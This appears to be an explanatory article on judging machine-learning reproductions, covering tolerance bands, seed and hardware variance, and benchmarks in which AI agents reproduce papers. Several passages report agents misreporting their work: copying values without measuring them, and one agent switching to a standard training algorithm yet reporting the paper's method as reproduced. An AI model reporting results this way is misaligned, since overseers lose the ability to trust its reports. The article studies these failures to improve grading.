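# Deciding when a machine learning result counts as successfully reproduced

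## What has to be decided, and the terms it uses

Reproducing a machine learning result means obtaining it again, either by running the code its authors released or by rebuilding their method from the paper. Researchers do this to check published work before they rely on it. Some now also use it to test AI agents, because reproducing a paper involves much of the same work as doing research, such as installing software, debugging code and running experiments. In both cases, the new number rarely equals the published one, so someone has to decide whether it is close enough.

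*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on devices too small for the usual training method. It reports 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, with 16 training images per class. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure as one of the targets in a benchmark for AI agents. If a second team repeats the experiment and gets 78.1% (an invented number), it is 1.3 percentage points short and has to record the attempt as a success or a failure.

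### Runs, metrics and seeds

A training run is one execution of the program that fits a model to data. The program starts with initial values for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. It measures the model's error on training examples, changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the cycle many times. The finished model then labels a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training, and the researchers use those labels to compute a metric, a single number that summarises performance. In the SharpZO case, the metric is accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly. In some runs, the team does no training and only computes the metric for a downloaded model that the authors released.

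Most training runs use random numbers, and SharpZO uses them in at least three places. It trains only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into a change to CLIP's text prompt. In the first stage of training, the program draws candidate lists at random and moves its search towards those with the lowest error. In the second stage, it shifts the current list slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and uses the difference in error to decide on the next step. A computer generates all these random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence each time. Choosing another, equally correct seed changes the sequence and the final model, and usually changes the accuracy slightly.

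Even with a fixed seed, processors, compiler settings and software libraries can all change the outcome, as Semmelrock, Kopeinik and colleagues (2023) found in their literature survey, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research*. Belz (2021) gives an example in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*. Two researchers had published a program that grades essays by language learners, with a score of 0.726 on a metric that runs from 0 to 1. Three other teams reran the original code under conditions as close to the original as they could manage, and each got 0.680. One of those teams then ran the same code with the same seed inside a packaged copy of a software environment and got 0.722. Belz attributes the difference between that team's two scores to the environment.

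A faithful run is one that carries out the experiment the paper specifies, whatever number comes out. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, put the problem into a short formula. They write the number Y from any attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the value that faithful runs would give on average, D is the shift that comes from departing from the specified experiment, and ε is run-to-run variation, which averages out to zero. The second team wants to know whether its D is zero. All it has is a gap of 1.3 points, and that gap could consist entirely of ε. The published score is one observation too, so 79.42% may have been a lucky draw. It may even contain a shift of its own, if the authors' code departs from their description: for one paper, Wang and colleagues found a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher in the released code than in the text.

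### Reproducing and replicating

The standard definitions do not settle how much agreement is enough. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, meaning their code, data and other materials. It is "replicated" when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed completely independently. So the second team attempted a reproduction if it ran the released SharpZO code, and a replication if it wrote its own. Both definitions require agreement "with stated precision" but do not specify how precise it must be.

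The committees that award such badges use their judgement to fill the gap. For computer systems conferences, sysartifacts' *Available Badges* asks reviewers to obtain results that are within an "allowed tolerance" and consistent with the paper's main claims. Reviewers for ACM SIGMOD, a database conference, look at overall behaviour, such as whether one algorithm is still significantly faster than another. They are not expected to get identical numbers unless they have identical hardware.

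"Reproduced" and "replicated" are used inconsistently. The ACM swapped its definitions of the two in 2020 to agree with other sciences; an earlier article in Communications of the ACM shows the old usage. It left the old badges in place, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means now. Individual authors also disagree. In the definitions Belz compares, one author argues that what machine learning researchers call reproducibility is really replicability, and that true reproducibility means reaching the same result by different means. Others define reproducing as running the same software on the same data. Usage varies among agent benchmarks too. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to "replicate" papers by writing the code from scratch, which fits the ACM's current usage, while Salunkhe and colleagues speak of reproducing a paper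 whether or not its authors released any code. "Reproduction" can cover both activities if the writer specifies which one is meant when the difference matters.

It matters most for how close a match to expect. Semmelrock and colleagues set out three degrees of reproducibility, which differ in what the second team changes:

- With the same code and the same data, the results should be exactly the same, and only a difference in hardware could excuse a discrepancy.
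- With new code on the same data, they should be almost the same.
- With new code on new data, it is enough that the findings hold, for example that SharpZO still beats its rivals on some other set of images.

Success with new code and new data is stronger evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that the original number was right. Requiring exact agreement is too strict in practice because, according to the same survey, neural networks often give different results when someone reruns identical code on identical data. A team that reruns the SharpZO code with a new seed should expect a result near 79.42%, though how near is an open question.

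### How a reproduction benchmark for AI agents works

In a reproduction benchmark, an AI agent, which is a language model that can issue computer commands and read their output, has to obtain one or more of the results in a published paper. RECLAIM consists of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one target in advance, usually the experiment that needs the least computing while still supporting the main claim. The agent gets the text of the paper, links to any materials released with it, the metric, the published value and a limited amount of computing time. It has to work out the exact settings, install the software, run the experiment and write a report. A second language model then grades the attempt. It treats the report as unproven, traces the number back to the command that produced it, compares it with the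 published value and assigns a score from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as reproduced. Other benchmarks grade smaller pieces of the work. Starace and colleagues, for example, divide 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, so an agent can earn partial credit. Both approaches produce a replication score, which is the share of targets, or the weighted share of requirements, that the agent meets.

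### Two ways of being wrong

The person or grading model that gives the verdict can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is calling a result reproduced when the experiment was done wrongly or the claim does not hold. A false rejection is calling a faithful run a failure.

In the SharpZO case, a wider tolerance makes a false rejection less likely but a false acceptance more likely. Suppose the rule accepts anything within 1 point of 79.42%, that is, from 78.42% to 80.42%. The second team's 78.1% fails, which is a false rejection if the team did everything right. When a paper states no tolerance for a single figure, Salunkhe and colleagues apply one of 5% of the published value. That widens the accepted range to 75.45% to 83.39%, and 78.1% passes. But suppose a third team's program skipped the first stage of SharpZO because of a bug and reached 76.5%. The narrow range rejects this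 result, and the wide one accepts it. A tolerance of 2 points would sort both teams correctly, but only because these invented results are far enough apart. If the faulty run had reached 78.3%, any range centred on 79.42% that included the faithful run would have included the faulty one too.

In real cases, the same 5% rule can be too strict or too generous. For the essay-grading program, it would accept scores down to 0.690 and reject all three teams that got 0.680 with the original code. It is too generous for another paper in RECLAIM, on a technique for training language models called LayerNorm Scaling. The target there is a perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better), and the rule accepts 24.47 to 27.05. That range includes 26.73, the paper's figure for the same model without the technique. A renamed setting in the released code kept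 the technique from switching on. The agent DeepSeek-V4-Flash found and fixed this, but a less careful agent could have trained the ordinary model and still produced a perplexity that the rule accepts.

For this reason graders also look at how a number was produced. Wang and colleagues gave four AI models 1,029 reproduction tasks each, together with the original authors' code. In the first round the models produced 3,473 numbers that matched, and an AI auditor rejected 330 of them, nearly one in ten, for faults such as copying a value without measuring it or computing the wrong statistic. A rule based only on matching numbers would have accepted all 330. Two people checked a sample of 818 outcomes and found that the auditor had missed 8 of the 39 invalid ones and wrongly flagged 4 of the 779 valid ones.

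False rejections are harder to count, since someone has to show that the failed run was faithful. In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent ran what looked like the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, while 73 attempts counted as reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human runs on the same machines for comparison, and say they cannot separate the agents' errors from the effects of seeds and hardware. If all 76 were false rejections, the overall success rate would be 37% instead of 18%. The true rate must be lower than 37%, because in at least one of the 76 the agent's own time limit cut short the run it needed for comparison. But it could lie anywhere in a wide range below that.

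Which mistake is worse depends on who is asking. A company that wants to build a product on SharpZO loses more from a false acceptance, while a reviewer about to announce that the published figure cannot be reproduced should worry more about a false rejection.

### The decisions, in order

Someone judging the 78.1% has to make several decisions, most of them before the rerun starts. They must first choose the target, which consists of a configuration, metric, statistic and published value. They then need to establish how much faithful runs of that experiment vary and use this to set the tolerance band, the range of values that will count as a match. If the paper claims an ordering or a trend, they must decide what observation would confirm it, and if the rerun will use a smaller model or less data, whether it can count at all. They must also decide how to interpret a miss, which may be due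 to the rerun, the paper or chance. Together these choices make up the success rule. Anyone who uses the rule to score agents must also decide how to combine the separate verdicts into one number.

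## Fixing the target before anything is run

Most papers report dozens of numbers, so a reproducer who waits for the result before choosing which one to compare it with can often find a match. In one RECLAIM run, the agent Qwen3.6-27B was rerunning TTPL, a method for finding short routes through thousands of cities. Its target was 3.25%, which is how much longer TTPL's routes are than the best ones when an optional component called MVDF is off. The agent got 2.86%. A programming error in the released script keeps MVDF on even when the user asks for it to be off, so the agent had measured the method with MVDF on, for which the paper reports 2.86%. The agent could have claimed an exact match if it had been allowed to choose the target after the run, but Salunkhe and colleagues had fixed it in advance, and their grader gave the run 6 out of 10, short of the 8 it needed.

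A team has the same freedom in choosing seeds. Suppose a faulty program lands inside the accepted range in one run out of five. A team that tries five seeds and reports the closest result has a 67% chance of showing a match. A team can also choose among checkpoints, the saved copies of a trained model. The current code for TabDPT, a model for tabular data, loads a later checkpoint than the one in the paper, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to use an older release to test the right one.

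Wang and colleagues set rules to prevent this kind of selection by the five people who made the reference runs for their benchmark. If a paper did not specify the seeds or the number of repetitions, each person had to choose them before looking at a score. Nobody could discard a valid run just because its result was far from the published one. Where a paper was ambiguous, they had to document the ambiguity instead of choosing the reading that gave the best match.

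### The parts of a complete target

A target needs seven pieces of information, because two people who read it should run the same experiment and compare the same numbers. The table gives all seven for SharpZO, using RECLAIM's record, which has a field for each except the statistic.

| Part | What it settles | SharpZO target |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the number is evidence for | The two-stage method improves CLIP's prompts without the usual training procedure |
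| Configuration | Model, method and settings | CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, SharpZO, 16 training images per class |
| Data split | Which examples the metric covers | EuroSAT test set |
| Metric | What to measure, and in which units | Test accuracy, in percent |
| Statistic | One run, a mean over seeds or the best of several | No separate field; the agent has to find it in the paper |
| Published value | The number to compare with | 79.42% |
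| Condition for success | What counts as a match | Close to the published value, by default within 5% of it |

The target value has to be one that the configuration can produce. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to draft their targets and told it to check this. For example, an average over 19 benchmarks cannot be the target for a run on only one of them.

The configuration also has to specify whether the reproducer must train the model or may evaluate one that the authors released. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the released model for CQ-DINO, a system that finds objects in photographs, and got the published average precision of 46.3%. The grader scored the run 4 out of 10 because the target's configuration described 24 passes of training, but RECLAIM had withheld that configuration from the agent. The benchmark's estimate for this target is 0.64 hours on one H100, a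 data-centre chip, which seems to fit an evaluation much better than a full training run. So the fault may lie in the target rather than the agent's work. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each target as requiring either the full procedure (631 targets) or only an evaluation (398 targets).

Small gaps in the other parts can matter just as much. The paper on the SemCoT method describes a test set of 300 questions, but the authors' file contains 200. Another paper in Wang and colleagues' set gives a single distance between mathematical expressions without explaining how to combine the four that the program computes. Claude Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60, but the published figure was an average, so the right answer was 15.

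### Single runs, means and best-of-N scores

Papers may report the score of one run, the mean over several seeds, or the best of several runs. These scores can differ even when every run is faithful. Suppose that SharpZO's accuracy follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds (an invented figure). The mean over five seeds has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45 points. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 points higher than a single run.

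Now suppose that the second team does everything right and accepts any result within 1 point of the published value. Its chance of success depends on which statistics it compares:

- If the paper reports a mean over five seeds and the team also averages five, it succeeds 89% of the time.
- If the paper reports a mean over five seeds and the team runs only one, it succeeds 64% of the time.
- If both the paper and the team use a single run, the figure is 52%.
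- If the paper reports the best of five and the team runs one, it is about 42%, and almost all the misses are too low.

Replacing a five-seed mean with a single run raises the rate of false rejections from 11% to 36%. It can also cause false acceptances, because a faulty program is more likely to reach the target by luck in one run than in an average of five.

RECLAIM's instructions tell agents to identify which statistic the paper reported and compute the same one. The target for TAMI, a method for predicting new links in a changing network, was an average precision of 98.89%, the mean of five runs. Muse Spark 1.2 trained the model with five seeds, got results between 98.88% and 98.92%, and reported their mean, 98.90%. The grader gave it full marks. The grading rules are less strict than the instructions, since a single run without a fixed seed can still score 9 out of 10 if its result is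 within the tolerance.

When a target is a mean over five seeds, Wang and colleagues treat that mean as one observation. Each of their five reproducers had to run all five seeds and average the scores, so the five reference values come from 25 runs. Pooling the 25 scores would have measured the spread of single runs, which is the wrong spread for judging a mean.

### How RECLAIM chose its targets, and what the agents achieved

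Authors usually emphasize their largest model or their full set of benchmarks, but the same paper often contains a smaller experiment that tests the same idea. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the central claim. For example, SharpZO takes 12.7 minutes on EuroSAT with one A100 chip, or about 0.07 hours on the faster H100. The agent has to run this small experiment in full, on the whole test set. Using small experiments makes it possible to cover 100 papers, but a success supports the headline result only indirectly.

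The researchers began with 3,414 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and drew a random sample of 1,000. A language model read each one, identified its central claim, drafted a target and searched for the code, data and weights (a trained model's parameters) that the authors had released. It fully verified 687 papers, of which 620 were suitable. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and selected 100, none of which needs more than 96 H100-hours or a paid AI service. They sorted the papers into three tiers:

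- Run (34 papers): the authors released code, data and weights, so the agent can use all three.
- Retrain (33 papers): there are no weights, so the agent has to train the model first.
- Reimplement (33 papers): there is no code, so the agent has to write the method from the paper's description.

The tiers are based on what is available, so they don't always reflect how much work remains. For example, SharpZO is in the Run tier because CLIP's weights are public, but the agent still has to train the prompt.

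Four agents attempted each paper once, with these results:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 13% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) | 10% |
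| All agents | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) | 73 of 400 (18%) |

In the totals, released weights made almost no difference to the success rate, while released code roughly doubled it. The best rates in the three tiers fell more steadily, from 41% to 27% to 15%, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only agent whose rate fell at every step. With one attempt at each of 33 or 34 papers, chance could explain its drop from Run to Retrain, but is less likely to explain its drop from Run to Reimplement.

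The agents used less than a fifth of the computing time they had, so it was not the main obstacle. Their most common error, which occurred in 63 runs, was writing their own version of a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini agents because of the cost, so the table probably understates what the strongest agents could do. The 18% is also not an estimate for NeurIPS as a whole, because the three tiers are equal in size here but not at the conference. Weighting them by their shares of the 687 verified papers gives about 21%.

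Fixing a target early does not guarantee that it is right. One of the 100 targets has no condition for success. The grader also had conflicting instructions for targets that contain a mistake. It was instructed in its prompt to trust the paper if the paper contradicted the target, but its scoring rules prohibited changing the metric, value or data split. Anyone who fixes targets in advance should also decide who may correct them, preferably someone who has not seen the results.

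### One claim or many

A single target gives a clear verdict, but most papers make several claims. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code for each paper without looking at the original code, and counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Of the 255 papers, 162 (64%) passed. The attempts began between 2012 and 2017, long before AI agents could do such work, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

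The 75% rule allows for an isolated failure, such as one misprinted entry in a table. But it gives every claim the same weight, so a paper with four claims passes when only its central claim fails. The outcome also depends on how the reproducer divides the paper into claims.

Wang and colleagues treated every number reported for a paper's own method in its main tables as a separate target, which gave 1,463 targets from 36 papers. Human reference runs agreed with the published number for 1,029 of them, and the agents attempted those. This approach covers more of each paper than a single target would, but it gives more weight to papers with large tables. One paper contributes 82 targets and another contributes 3. The numbers in a table are also not independent. For FlashOptim, a set of memory-saving training algorithms, Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced none of the 30 numbers with the original code,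 while Claude Opus 5 reproduced all 30. A single obstacle probably caused all of Gemini's failures, but it was counted 30 times.

Wang and colleagues published counts for each paper, so we can apply several rules to the same runs, treating each figure as a claim. In the first round, Opus 5 used the original code and reproduced 918 of the 1,029 figures, or 89%. Choosing one figure at random from each paper would give 87.5% on average. If a paper needs 75% of its figures to match, 30 of the 36 papers pass, or 83%. If every figure must match, 14 pass, or 39%.

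Pinning one result per paper is a sensible choice for a benchmark designer who wants to cover many papers with few resources, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a whole paper. Requiring every figure to be reproduced penalises long papers, because a single slip is enough to fail. *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of its new track for reproducibility studies, rejects a single verdict per paper, asking instead for tests of specific claims and welcoming partial confirmations. A list of claims with a verdict on each is more informative to a human reader than any of these percentages, but a benchmark still has to combine the verdicts somehow.

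### Results better than the published one

Reproducers disagree about whether to accept a result that beats the original. When no other criterion applied, Raff accepted a figure within 10% of the published one "or better", and more than once got better results than the authors had. Wang and colleagues set an upper and a lower limit for every target, so a result that is too good fails. RECLAIM uses both approaches. For 62 of its papers, the agent has to land close to a figure, either above or below it. For another 35, it has to clear a threshold or beat a baseline (a rival method, or the same model without the new technique), and any better result passes.

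There is a case for accepting better results, because authors usually mean their method is at least this good, and someone who wants to use it loses nothing if it turns out to be better. But a surprisingly good result may come from a different experiment. The TTPL run is an example, because shorter routes are better and the agent described its 2.86% as an improvement on the target. A more extreme case involved a method for training compressed image classifiers, with a target of 79.01% accuracy. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote its own version of the paper's training rule, but the classifier barely learned anything with it. The agent then switched to a standard training algorithm, reached 89.26% and reported a success, although that result didn't test the paper's method.

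A reproduction can beat the published number and still weaken the claim behind it. In the LayerNorm Scaling experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got a perplexity of 24.93 with the technique, better than the published 25.76. But the model without the technique improved more, from the published 26.73 to 25.07, so the technique's benefit shrank from 0.97 to 0.14, on a single seed.

Whether the target limits the result on one side or both should depend on the claim. If the question is whether an experiment gives a particular value, the limits should apply on both sides. If the claim is a minimum, a better result can pass, provided someone checks that it came from the right experiment. The target should specify which of these applies, because a team with a flattering result has a reason to prefer the more generous reading.

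### When the paper and the code disagree

Disagreements between papers and their code are common. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to compare the two and recorded 238 contradictions, affecting 669 targets. People did not verify these findings, and nobody measured how much each one changes the results. When a paper and its code conflict, Wang and colleagues follow the paper and record the discrepancy. Salunkhe and colleagues also tell their grader to take the procedure from the paper, and the grader gave credit to agents that corrected the released code to match it.

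The main argument for following the code is that it produced the published number. If the authors used a setting that differs from their description, a team that follows the description may do everything right and still not reproduce that number. Wang and colleagues list mismatches between paper and code among the main reasons some targets still failed after they had repaired the released materials.

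The public code is not always the code that produced the reported result. LayerNorm Scaling was submitted for review with a working copy of its code, and only the public repository had the fault that disabled the technique. The TAMI paper sets a parameter called gamma to 0.9, but the public training script never passes that value on, so the program uses 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 set gamma to 0.9 before its five runs. Its score closely matched the paper's, which is consistent with the paper having used 0.9, but only a run with gamma at 0.5 could show whether the setting affects the score.

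Raff avoided the dispute by not reading the code, and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before the reproduction succeeded. This is a good test of whether the written description is sufficient, but it cannot explain a failure caused by something the authors did but never described.

When the paper and the released code disagree, following the paper is the better default, because the claim is about the method the paper describes. If there is enough computing time, both versions are worth running. If only the code's setting gives the published value, the paper probably misdescribes the experiment. If only the paper's setting does, the released code is probably at fault. If both do, the disagreement does not matter for that target. Older versions of the code can also help. For HELIX, a method for filling gaps in time series, Opus 5 rebuilt the model as the paper describes it but kept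 the training settings from the current code. Wang and colleagues' system later found an earlier version of the repository that matched the paper's model, and a new attempt using that version's settings agreed with the reference runs on both figures they examined.

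## Measuring how much a result varies between runs and machines

After fixing the target, a team needs to know how much the results of faithful runs usually differ. In the formula from Wang and colleagues, Y = μ + D + ε, that depends on ε, the random variation. Its size is usually measured by its standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a run's result and the average. If the results follow a bell curve, about two in three fall within one standard deviation of the average, and about 19 in 20 within two.

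### What more runs can and cannot remove

Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation of ε by √n but doesn't change D, the shift caused by departing from the experiment. Suppose again that SharpZO's accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, and that a bug lowers it by 3 points. One run of the faulty program will be 3 points too low, give or take 1, and an average of 25 runs will still be 3 points too low, give or take 0.2.

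The published figure has its own ε, which a second team cannot reduce by averaging its own runs. If the published 79.42% came from a single run, the gap between it and another faithful run has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 points. A gap at least as large as the second team's 1.3 points would then occur by chance about 35% of the time. If the team had averaged 25 runs and still got 78.1%, the standard deviation of the gap would be 1.02 points, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. More reruns could not bring the standard deviation below 1 point, because the published run alone contributes that much.

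*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), which proposes a design for small language models, bases its early experiments on a run with seed 42 that reached a perplexity of 13.90. The researchers later trained the same model with five seeds, including 42, and got a mean of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. Seed 42 gave the worst result of the five, so most faithful reruns should reach a slightly lower perplexity than 13.90.

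Whether an influence acts as D or as ε depends partly on how a team arranges its runs. If all five runs use the same GPU (the type of chip that does most machine learning computation), any effect of that GPU shifts all five results equally. If the runs use five different machines, the effect varies and adds to the spread. Wang and colleagues' five reproducers worked on separate servers, so their spread can include differences between machines as well as between seeds.

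Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a formula for what happens when runs share something. Let V be the variance of one run (the square of its standard deviation), k the number of runs, and ρ the correlation between runs that the shared setting causes. The variance of the average is

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

Averaging over more runs reduces the variance of the mean, but only down to ρV, where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand runs are about as informative as five independent ones. Researchers tested this by training models up to 100 times while changing only the initial weights, which was the usual practice. At best, the average was as precise as the average of two runs in which everything varied, including the data sample and the search for good settings.

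### Variation that arises in training

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured several sources of variation one at a time. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. For each source they did 100 runs, holding the other sources fixed:

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
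|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points |
| Order of the training examples | 0.25 points |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 points |
| Arithmetic in cuDNN, a library of GPU routines | 0.22 points |
| All of these | 0.26 points |

The last figure is much lower than the 0.47 or so we would see if the four effects were independent and added up, because training amplifies any difference, however small, to about the same final size. To show this, Summers and Dinneen trained a model twice with every source fixed, but changed one weight in the second run by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the models scored 90.0% and 90.12%. Over 100 runs, such tiny changes produced about as much spread as any source in the table.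 Controlling one source therefore does little to reduce the spread while another still varies.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss (the error that training minimises) varied between training runs of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed and 0.0082 when both changed. With five runs for each figure, these differences are too small to show which source causes more variation.

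It is still worth checking what a "seed" controls in a particular program. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the initial weights but did not affect how the program shuffled the data, so all three runs in each group used the examples in the same order. The researchers call their standard deviations a lower bound. Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that the true values may not be much higher.

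Bouthillier and colleagues studied two further sources of variation in five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Drawing a new sample of the data for training and testing caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights or the data order generally caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the search for hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, caused about as much variation, on average, as changing the initial weights. A reproduction avoids both sources if the paper gives its exact data split and final settings. Otherwise, the team has to make its own choices, which add to the spread. For SharpZO, that would include choosing which 16 images per class to train on.

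### Why the order of additions matters

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common in language models. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can only represent steps of 1/128, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Now add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

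- Starting with the small numbers, 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer stores 1.0078.
- Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps between the numbers it can represent, both orders give the same answer here, but other sums can still differ in the last digit.

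A GPU adds up long lists of numbers by dividing them among many small processors and combining the subtotals. How it divides them can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the model processes together). Some routines also combine subtotals in whatever order they become ready, so the last digits of the total can change even when the same program runs twice on the same machine. The change in a single operation is tiny (Summers and Dinneen measured 0.003% in one test of cuDNN), but training amplifies it, just as it amplifies a change to one weight.

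Text generation can also amplify this variation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. But the top two are sometimes nearly tied, and their order can change between runs. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the outputs differ by one word, every later token is based on a different text, so the final answers may differ too. Yuan and colleagues also tested a model that reasons at length before it answers on 500 mathematics problems. When they changed the hardware set-up, over 90% of its answers diverged at some point in BF16,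 compared with 2.2% in FP32.

### Hardware and batch size

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used greedy decoding throughout, so no seed was involved. On AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation between set-ups of 9.15 points, or almost three problems. On the larger MATH500 set it was 1.04 points. In FP32, the two figures fell to 0 and 0.12. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose answers are far shorter, varied by only 1.71 points on AIME'24 in BF16. Using FP32 would remove most of this variation, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs.

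Hardware seems to matter less when the program samples tokens and the team averages many answers. With 64 answers per AIME'24 problem, the averages for all four models varied by less than 1 point between set-ups in every number format. Sampling alone would cause about that much variation, so these averages show no clear sign that any one machine shifts the results.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters and found larger differences, of up to 8 points in average AIME'24 scores. Each average covered ten seeds, and single runs on this test commonly have a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points. Five such averages would typically span about 4 points by chance, so the hardware may account for only part of the 8-point difference.

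### Software

The programs that run a trained language model can have larger effects. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five of these programs, called inference engines, with a standard reference library. It kept the models, prompts, number format and GPU the same, used greedy decoding, and repeated every evaluation with 12 seeds. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the highest and lowest score was 3.3 points. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 78.47% with the reference library and 61.87% with an engine called Ollama.

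Ollama's score was the same for all 12 seeds, so a team using only Ollama would have measured a spread of zero while being 16.6 points away from the reference. Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two hidden defaults. Ollama penalises tokens the model has already used, and turning off this penalty raised the score by 11.67 points. It also adds an extra marker to the start of the prompt, and removing that raised the score by 7.35 points. Both defaults count as D because they change the specified experiment, and both are easy to correct once noticed.

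Smaller differences remained after these corrections. Several engines save time by reusing earlier calculations for the beginning of a prompt, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Turning off this reuse raised the same model's score on GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, by 3.54 points in Ollama, but lowered it by 0.51 in another engine. No optimisation of this kind consistently helped or harmed the scores. Across many engines, these effects therefore behave more like ε, although a team that uses only one engine cannot average them out.

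Reproducers often don't know which engine the original researchers used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers ran language models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine.

Results also vary with the training software and its version. The essay-grading program, for example, scored 0.680 in one environment and 0.722 in another. Pietrowski and Gajda (2021), in *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks*, reported that a network learned better on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. They retracted the paper after the difference failed to appear with a second software library, and concluded that the first library probably had a bug. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026), a small study of the order in which a model sees its training data, found that changing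 the order had a large effect with Nvidia's software but not with Apple's.

### How the spread differs between kinds of experiment

Image classification has some of the best-measured spreads, because small classifiers train in seconds or minutes. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 10,000 times, each with a different seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 points, but the best seed beat the worst by 1.82. Picard also fine-tuned existing models on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, by training them further, and found a spread of about 0.1 points.

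Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, used 60,000 runs per setting to find out whether lucky seeds produce better models. They mostly don't. In fully trained models, the best quarter of runs on one half of the CIFAR-10 test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Nearly all the spread came from the limited size of the test set: each model gets a slightly different selection of the difficult images right. If a model's errors on different examples are independent, the variance of its accuracy is

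(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

where n is the number of test examples and eᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. For the fully trained models, this formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

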